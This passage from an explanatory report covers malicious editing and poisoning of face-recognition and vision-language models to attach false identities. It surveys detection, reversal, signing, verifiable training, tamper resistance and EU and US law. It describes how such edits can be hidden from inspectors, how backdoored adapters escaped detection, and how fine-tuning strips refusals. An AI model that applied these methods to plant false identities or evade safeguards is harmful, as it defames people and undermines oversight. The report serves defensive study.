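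Edits made with other methods are harder to reverse. For MEMIT, the best result on Qwen2.5 was 54.9%. Reversing AlphaEdit required removing 475 components from each edited matrix in GPT2-XL and 2,162 in Llama 3, which restored 81% and 64% of the answers, respectively. Mao and colleagues conclude that changes to the weights are difficult to revert without the original model, which is a fair description of these methods.

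Still, a model often retains the old answer after an edit. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) found that different ROME and MEMIT edits depend on a common subset of the edited weights. They trained a single mask that switches those weights off, and it reversed 80% of the edits used in training and more than 70% of new ones. Applying the mask during editing cut the edit success rate from 98% to 38%, so it might also help block edits.

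An edited model's old answers can be recovered without changing its weights. In *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026) learned a reusable addition to the input that steers the model back towards its earlier response. Across three language models and five editing techniques, this recovered the original answers for 80.07% of the edited facts held back for testing.

Both studies suggest that edits suppress knowledge more than they erase it. This is consistent with LLaVA's behavior, since it kept choosing Biden's university after an edit had made it call him Trump. If the model could not identify a private person's face before the edit, there is no earlier answer to recover, so the best outcome for that person is that the false name disappears.

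### A missing dimension in face recognition

Merging two people in a face-recognition network leaves a different trace, because it lowers the rank of the network's last matrix. Training is noisy enough that an unedited last matrix almost certainly has full rank, so an inspector can look for a singular value of zero, as Zehavi and colleagues point out in *Facial Misrecognition Systems*. They found that the edit barely changes the other singular values.

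In the earlier three-dimensional example, the projection that merged A and B has singular values of 1, 1 and 0. In FaceNet, one of the 512 singular values would be zero, and each further merge or shattering would add another zero. Checking for zeros takes a single calculation and doesn't require photographs or the original network. However, it doesn't show which people the edit affects, or whether the attacker merged two people or made one person unmatchable. Compressing a network for legitimate reasons could also produce zeros.

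Zehavi and colleagues also found that an attacker can hide this sign, so its absence doesn't prove that a network is unedited. Khan and colleagues' comparison of the last two layers is a useful second check because it looks at how the network treats pairs of faces.

### Language models as inspectors

In November 2026, researchers at MIT reported that GPT-6 Astra could describe what a small neural network did by reading its raw weights. If this worked on larger models, an inspector could ask one AI system to look for edits in another. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, during a three-day project at the Alan Turing Institute in London.

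The researchers gave Astra the weights of two small language models as plain text, told it that one was poisoned, and did not let it run any code. The poisoned model wrote gibberish whenever a secret keyword appeared. Astra picked the right model in all 10 runs when the poison had been present throughout training. When the researchers had added the poison to a finished model, which is closer to model editing, Astra was right in 7 of 10 runs. Random guessing would do at least that well about 17% of the time.

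In a harder test, Astra compared two adapters, small sets of weights that change a model's behaviour. One made the model lie or run a scam, and the other gave it a harmless persona. Astra identified the malicious adapter in 23 of 32 attempts, which is unlikely to be luck, though the tests used only four adapters. When the malicious adapter contained a backdoor, Astra did no better than chance, getting 13 and 17 of 32 right at two levels of reasoning effort. It never found a trigger or described what a malicious model did. If a model had been edited to attach a false identity to a face, a result like this would at best show that one of two models looked suspicious, but not whom it misnamed.

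*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026), a broader benchmark that appeared the same month, sets 42 tasks on networks ranging from about 2,000 to 7 billion parameters. The AI systems could analyse weights with code but not train the networks, and the rules strictly limited how often they could run them. Scores range from 0 to 1, with deductions for side effects.

| WeightBench task | GPT-6.1-sol | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | DeepSeek v4-flash |
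|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading weights | 0.928 | 0.744 | 0.656 | 0.470 |
| Repairing a network | 0.571 | 0.404 | 0.381 | 0.187 |
| Recognising impossible edits | 0.260 | 0.492 | 0.500 | 0.181 |
| Writing a network from scratch | 0.863 | 0.829 | 0.569 | 0.000 |
| Compressing a network without data | 0.220 | 0.207 | 0.225 | 0.238 |

GPT-6.1-sol attempted only nine of the 13 repair tasks. All the scores are lower bounds, because runs that broke or may have broken the rules count as zero until a person reviews them.

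One of the reading tasks is very close to edit detection, because the system has to work out what fine-tuning taught a model from the difference in its weights. Undoing an edit this way looks less promising, since no system's repairs to language models came near the quality of repairs made by ordinary training. The Claude models also did no better than guessing at whether a requested edit was impossible or just difficult.

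Ahmed (2026) argues in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* that a language model may correctly identify what a network learned by drawing on its own knowledge of public datasets rather than by reading the weights. Goworek and colleagues checked for this by shuffling the weights of game-playing networks, and both Astra and Opus 5.5 then did no better than chance. On networks that the researchers had trained themselves for three games, however, Astra recovered the board's layout but mostly missed the rules. Finding a false identity requires the harder kind of reading, like recovering the rules, because the inspector needs to know what the model will do with a particular face.

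### Questioning a vision-language model

None of the papers cited here tested a way to detect or reverse edits in a vision-language model. The diagnostic questions in EC-Bench could be used to audit a model without access to its weights, but this is an inference from how edited models behaved, and nobody has yet shown that it works as a defence.

An auditor who suspects that someone has edited a model to identify Jack Webb as Joseph Cotten would show it several photographs of Webb and ask who he is, then ask in text alone who the actor Jack Webb is. If the model answers "Joseph Cotten" to both questions, it has probably linked the two names. The auditor could then ask the same text question about a third actor to check whether the model now gives Cotten's name to everybody.

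The auditor would also ask about the pictured man's birthplace and career. The answers could help distinguish an edit from an ordinary error. A model that mistakes Webb for Cotten should also give Cotten's biography, just as the model that mistook Messi for Mac Allister gave Mac Allister's club. An edited model may answer "Cotten" but give Webb's birthplace. This contradiction would suggest an edit but not prove one, since unedited models also get facts wrong. The contradiction may also disappear if the edited model reasons in writing, as noted earlier.

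Even unedited models scored well above zero on the identity-confusion test that Wu and colleagues used, so the auditor needs a baseline. The best baseline is the original model's answers to the same questions, or those of several unrelated models if the original is unavailable.

The text-only test would miss some edits, notably fine-tuning of the vision side, which cannot affect answers to questions without a picture. Photographs of other people would be a better test for this fine-tuning, because it changes so many answers about other images. MEND edits to the early layers of MiniGPT-4 could be harder to detect. They raised confusion only from 31.8% to 42.9% and preserved 76.9% of the answers about other images, although they also succeeded less often in attaching the false name.

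To check for a false claim about someone, such as a conviction for fraud, the auditor should query the model once with the person's photograph and once with their written name, because an edit may affect only one of the answers.

A private person is much harder to protect this way. The model probably has no biographical information about her that would contradict the false name, and a text question about her has no expected answer. She could upload several photographs of herself, taken in different clothes and places, and see whether the model keeps giving the same stranger's name. If it does, the cause might be an edit or ordinary confusion with a lookalike, and she would first need a reason to test that particular model.

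## What can developers, model-sharing sites and the law do to prevent it?

A private person cannot test every model that might misidentify her, so prevention mostly depends on the people who build, host and deploy models. Some safeguards, such as signed files, are already in use, while others, such as a model that only its maker can edit, are still proposals.

### Signed files

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file. SHA-256, a common choice, reduces a file of any size to 256 bits, and changing a single weight in a model produces a completely different hash. A publisher signs the hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If someone downloads a signed model, edits one matrix and uploads the edited version, the original signature will not match it.

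*Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced a free program that signs models of any size and format. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025. Each signature covers a list of hashes for all the model's files, so nobody can swap one file unnoticed. OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025) describes a prototype for Kaggle, Google's sharing site, that automatically signs each model on upload with the uploader's account identity and records the event in a public log.

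Hugging Face uploaders can choose to sign each change to a model's files and earn a "Verified" badge, as the site's *Signing commits with GPG* explains. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse in the Hugging Face* (2023) found signed changes in only 132 of 63,182 repositories (0.21%), though the share may have risen since. The site's *Hub documentation* also lists scans for malware, leaked secrets and pickle files, a format that can run code when opened. A false identity edited into a model would pass these scans because it consists of ordinary numbers in a weight file.

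A valid signature shows who published a file and that nobody has changed it since, but the contents may still be false. An attacker can validly sign an edited model uploaded under their own account. Google's (2025) guarantee holds only if the training infrastructure is trustworthy. If an employee edited a model before the company signed it, the falsehood would carry the company's signature. Signing works best against copies passed off as a well-known publisher's model. It can also link a malicious file to an account, which would help a victim who wanted to sue.

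The original signature also stops being useful once somebody compresses the model. Many people run quantised models, whose weights have been rounded to fewer bits to fit on an ordinary computer, and third parties often do the rounding. An independent checker can repeat the rounding and compare hashes, but only with a full record of how the publisher did it. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most downloaded repositories in GGUF, a format used to run language models locally, and found that none recorded enough detail to repeat the rounding.

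Compressed model files are hard to reproduce mostly because the settings used to make them were not recorded. When Liu and Tsai worked out two missing settings for four repositories of Qwen models, seven of the eight compressed files matched the published ones bit for bit. They also found a compiler setting that made the results agree across all the machines they tested, with almost no loss of quality. Without exact agreement, a checker has to decide whether small differences are innocent. Their statistical test detected random tampering above a certain level but missed a targeted change, which is what an identity edit is. Repeating the compression doesn't help if the attacker edited the full-precision model first, because the repetition reproduces the edit.

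### Proof of how a model was trained

In the position paper discussed earlier, *Editing Large Language Models Poses Serious Safety Risks*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) propose checking whether a published model really results from the training its publisher claims. This would catch their hypothetical news-summarising model, since training on news alone would not produce weights that contain a malicious edit.

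Developers can prove how they trained a model without revealing the training data by using a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a calculation was done correctly while keeping chosen inputs secret. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a system that proves a model came from a public base model through a declared training procedure on a particular dataset. The trainer first publishes a commitment to the dataset, a fingerprint that prevents later substitutions. In *zkLoRA* (2025), Liao, Wang and colleagues produced such proofs for language models with up to 13 billion parameters. Their system covers LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices.

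Producing the proof is slow. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, report that proving one LoRA step takes 122 to 249 seconds on a data-centre graphics processor, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. Proving a run of 1,000 steps would take between 34 and 69 hours. A company could pay for that much processor time more easily than a hobbyist could. Checking a finished proof takes seconds at most, so a sharing site could do it for every upload.

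The proof rules out an undeclared edit after training, but it doesn't show that the training data is accurate. If the training set labels a photograph of Jack Webb "Joseph Cotten", a run that follows the declared procedure will produce a model that misnames Webb, along with a valid proof. Someone who inspected the data might notice that label but would probably miss the poisoned photographs in *Shadowcast*, which looked normal and had accurate captions. With a zero-knowledge proof, the person checking may never see the dataset.

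Methods that need less computing require more trust. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a prototype platform that trains the model itself and issues a signed record with hashes of the data and the model. Users have to trust the platform, and developers have to accept its fixed workflow. Xia and colleagues also mention secure hardware, which is fast but requires trust in the chip maker, and replaying parts of the training from saved checkpoints, which gives only statistical assurance.

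### Declaring and reviewing edits

Youssef and colleagues also propose a voluntary "Edit Declaration Badge". Publishers would disclose which editing methods they used and which facts they changed, and sharing sites would reward them with a badge and a prominent place in curated collections.

An attacker would leave the malicious edit undeclared, perhaps while declaring several harmless corrections. The badge might then make the model look more trustworthy. But honest declarations would still help inspectors, because the detectors described earlier need a list of facts to check. If the publisher's original model is also available, an inspector could repeat the declared edits on it and check whether the result differs from the edited model.

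Many publishers might not list their edits to a model. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports that only 29.6% of 1.92 million models on Hugging Face have a base model listed in the field provided for it, and 7.1% have their training datasets listed. Publishers who leave those fields blank seem unlikely to list individual edits.

Two papers on editing models that handle images make related suggestions, though neither tests them. Fu and colleagues recommend human review of high-stakes edits and systematic red-teaming, in which testers try to expose harmful behaviour by asking about each edited fact both with a picture and in text alone. *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?* calls for safeguards and openness about modifications.

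A company could stop a careless or malicious employee from releasing a harmful edit if nobody can change the released weights without review. To check an edit that names a person in a photograph, the reviewer would need reliable evidence of who that person is, such as a dated picture from a known source.

### Weights that resist editing

The most ambitious proposal from Youssef and colleagues is a model that allows only "conditional edits". The developer would train it so that any edit made without a private key damaged its general abilities, and would keep the key or share it with trusted organisations. An attacker could still change the weights, but the edited model would work too poorly to be useful.

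Youssef and colleagues give no method for building such a model and acknowledge that doing so may be difficult. Quantisation slightly changes almost every weight, and people who download open models expect to compress and fine-tune them. The lock would have to tolerate these changes while reacting to a rank-one update in a single matrix. It also wouldn't stop an attacker from adding IKE-style text to the prompt.

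Research on tamper-resistant weights has mostly pursued a different goal, keeping a model refusing harmful requests after someone fine-tunes it. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced TAR, a well-known method of this kind. Developers have reported that such defences survive thousands of steps of hostile training, but independent testers have reported that the best survive several hundred.

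In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight language models more systematically, including five with added defences. They tried nine kinds of tampering and searched for the most damaging settings of each. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of knowledge and reasoning. They scored harmfulness from 0 to 1, giving higher scores to more compliant, specific and convincing answers to harmful requests. Every model exceeded 0.74 under at least one attack. The TAR defence lowered the worst harmfulness score by 0.12 compared with the undefended model, but it also lowered the knowledge test score from about 0.45 to 0.18 before any attack.

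Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves, and none withstood the full set of attacks. Against a much weaker attack, with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data, a tuned version of a defence called Booster lowered the harmfulness of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. On a Llama model of the same size, it lowered harmfulness only from 0.56 to 0.41.

These defences may not stop an identity edit, even though it can be smaller than the weakened attack, because they protect refusals. A model can keep refusing to help with a bomb while it calls Jack Webb by another man's name. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) likewise observes that defences built into a model mainly preserve safety behaviour. It aims to stop a released model from learning a capability chosen in advance. For faces, a developer would have to anticipate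 which of many possible false names an attacker might use.

*A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (April 2025) stated that nobody had yet researched a specific defence against editing attacks. The mask that Holmov and colleagues later tested on text models is a step towards one, but it blocks edits only if the person making the edit applies it, and an attacker with a private copy of the weights would not.

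### Assistants that decline to name a face

A company can also stop its assistant from naming people in images at all. Anthropic's developer documentation has stated that Claude will refuse to name them. OpenAI reported in its 2023 system card for GPT-4V, an early ChatGPT model that accepted images, that it had trained the model to refuse to identify people from photographs. Companies revise these rules, and not every assistant has followed them. Grok named Elon Musk from a doctored image in experiments by Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues.

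Consistently refusing to name people in pictures would prevent the simplest harm, because a user who asks "Who is this?" would get no name. The model might still make a damaging claim about an unnamed person, or repeat a false claim about someone named in the caption.

The rule also doesn't bind anyone who modifies an open-weight model. The downloaded weights don't include the filters on a company's servers. They do include any refusals the model was trained to give, but the TamperBench results suggest that fine-tuning would remove these. Training a model to give a false name also teaches it to answer when asked who is pictured.

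### Removing a face to protect its owner

Researchers also use editing to remove personal information from models. In *Private Memorization Editing* (2025), a team attacked the text-only models GPT-J and GPT-Neo to find memorised personal information, then edited the weights to remove it and checked that the models still worked normally. The method requires access to the training data, which is easier for a developer to get than for the person whose details are at risk.

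Similar work exists for faces. In *Generative Unlearning for Any Identity* (2024), Seo and colleagues used a single picture to remove a person's likeness from an image generator. In *Single Image Unlearning* (2024), Li, Wei and colleagues used one picture to make vision-language models stop recognising a chosen subject.

These protective edits can use the same mathematics as malicious ones. UCE makes an artist's name produce the same output as the word "art". Making a private person's name produce the same output as "a person" would detach the name from the face, while making it produce the same output as a murderer's name would give the victim a false identity. A defence that blocked all unauthorised edits would therefore also prevent anyone except the keyholder from removing a person's face.

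Removal may also be less complete than it looks. The method Baser and colleagues used to recover old answers from edited text-only models could help undo a malicious edit, but it could also recover information about someone who wants to be forgotten. Copies of the model downloaded before the removal also still contain the face.

### European duties on security and accuracy

Article 15(5) of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be resilient against unauthorised third parties trying to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against data poisoning and against model poisoning, which the Act describes as manipulation of pre-trained components used in training. This wording could plausibly cover a vendor that builds its product on a secretly edited face-recognition network, though it does not mention model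 editing by name.

Youssef and colleagues cite the article as recognition that someone could maliciously alter a language model, but the article applies only to high-risk systems. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that identify people remotely by comparing their faces with a database. A general chatbot is not high-risk merely because it can answer questions about photographs. The duty falls on the provider that puts the system on the market, so it does not directly penalize the person who made the edit.

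The original timetable made these duties apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to no later than 2 December 2027 for uses such as biometric identification, and no later than 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A claim about a system already in use would therefore depend first on which timetable applies to it.

Article 14(5) might do more for someone in Angela Lipps's position. It requires at least two competent people to verify a remote biometric identification separately before anyone acts on it. They could catch a false match whether it came from an edit or an ordinary error. But EU or national law can exempt police and border authorities from this requirement as disproportionate. The requirement also follows the same disputed timetable.

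Article 5 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already requires personal data to be accurate. It obliges the controller, the party that decides why and how to use the data, to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay. Article 16 gives people the right to have inaccurate data about them corrected. A company that records a customer under a wanted man's name because a model misidentified her photograph clearly has to correct its record.

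It is less clear whether anyone has to correct the model. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in 2024 that language models do not store personal data, while the European Data Protection Board concluded later that year that it depends on the model. Even if a model's weights do not count as personal data, the victim may still have a claim over the model's answers.

A Norwegian case could test this. In March 2025, the privacy group noyb filed a complaint on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, whom ChatGPT had falsely described as the murderer of two of his children. ChatGPT mixed the invented crime with true details, including his home town. In response to an earlier complaint, OpenAI had argued that it could block information about a person but could not correct an individual false fact. Model editing weakens that argument, though its poor results on facts connected to a new identity show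 that a correction may be only partial.

### Defamation

A defamation claim generally requires a false statement that damages someone's reputation and was made to at least one other person. In the United States, the victim normally also has to show fault. A private person must show at least negligence, and a public figure must show that whoever made the statement knew it was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true.

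The fault requirement has protected AI companies. ChatGPT's answer to a journalist falsely described the radio host Mark Walters as accused of embezzlement. Walters sued, and in May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI. It held that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the answer as fact, given the warnings about errors and other signs that it was unreliable. It also found that OpenAI had not been negligent and that Walters could not recover damages.

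An attacker who deliberately links a private person's face to a crime would find it much harder to deny fault. The victim would still have to prove who made the edit, and a signed upload might help with that. The victim would also have to prove that somebody saw and understood the false answer, which a saved conversation could do. No court appears to have decided such a case in a reported judgment.

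The case closest to a merged identity began in 2023, when Jeffery Battle, an aerospace expert, sued Microsoft because Bing had combined his biography with that of Jeffrey Leon Battle, a convicted terrorist. The court sent the case to arbitration in 2024, so it did not decide whether combining two real people is defamatory. Courts elsewhere may be less lenient than the one in Georgia. In September 2025, a Hamburg court provisionally ordered xAI to stop repeating a false statement Grok had made about the campaign group Campact.

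### Who would answer for an edited model?

The person who edits the model is the most to blame and may be the hardest to find. Breaking into a company's systems to change a model is a crime in most countries. But someone who edits a downloaded copy usually has permission to change it, so the legal case would rest on publishing the result, under defamation or data protection law. The GDPR exempts purely personal or household activity, but that exemption would probably not cover publishing a model to everyone on the internet.

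The EU's AI Act is poorly suited to dealing with someone who edits a model to attach false or prejudicial identities to faces or images. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model generally takes on the duties of its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training's computing power. An edit that takes a few seconds uses far less than that, however much harm it does.

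Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a model-sharing site is generally not liable for illegal content that a user uploads if it doesn't know about the content and acts promptly once it does. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act gives websites broad immunity for content that others provide. It remains untested whether a weight file is illegal content merely because it would produce a defamatory answer. A victim would have a better chance of getting the file removed by sending the site the photograph, the question and the model's answer, so that the site can reproduce the result.

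Whoever deploys the model is often the easiest party to identify and the closest to the harm. An employer or police force that records a false identification as fact can be responsible for its own decision, even if a stranger edited the model. The Kentucky ruling in favour of Alain Vizcay Osorio concerned a detective's reliance on a face match, and Vizcay Osorio's claim did not depend on why the software had made the error. In Miao and colleagues' scenario, the attacker also runs the online service, so the editor and the deployer are the same person.

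The original developer's liability is the least certain. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* argues that developers may fail to meet a standard of reasonable care if malicious users can easily adapt their models to cause critical harm. But Hossain and colleagues tampered successfully with every model they tested. A developer could argue that reasonable care cannot require a protection nobody knows how to build. A victim could answer that a developer who knows no such protection exists should not release weights that can recognise faces.

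The EU's revised Product Liability Directive might help some victims. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and makes cybersecurity a factor in whether a product is defective. It provides compensation for injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage and data loss, but not for damage to reputation alone. It also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which could exclude many of the models people share online.
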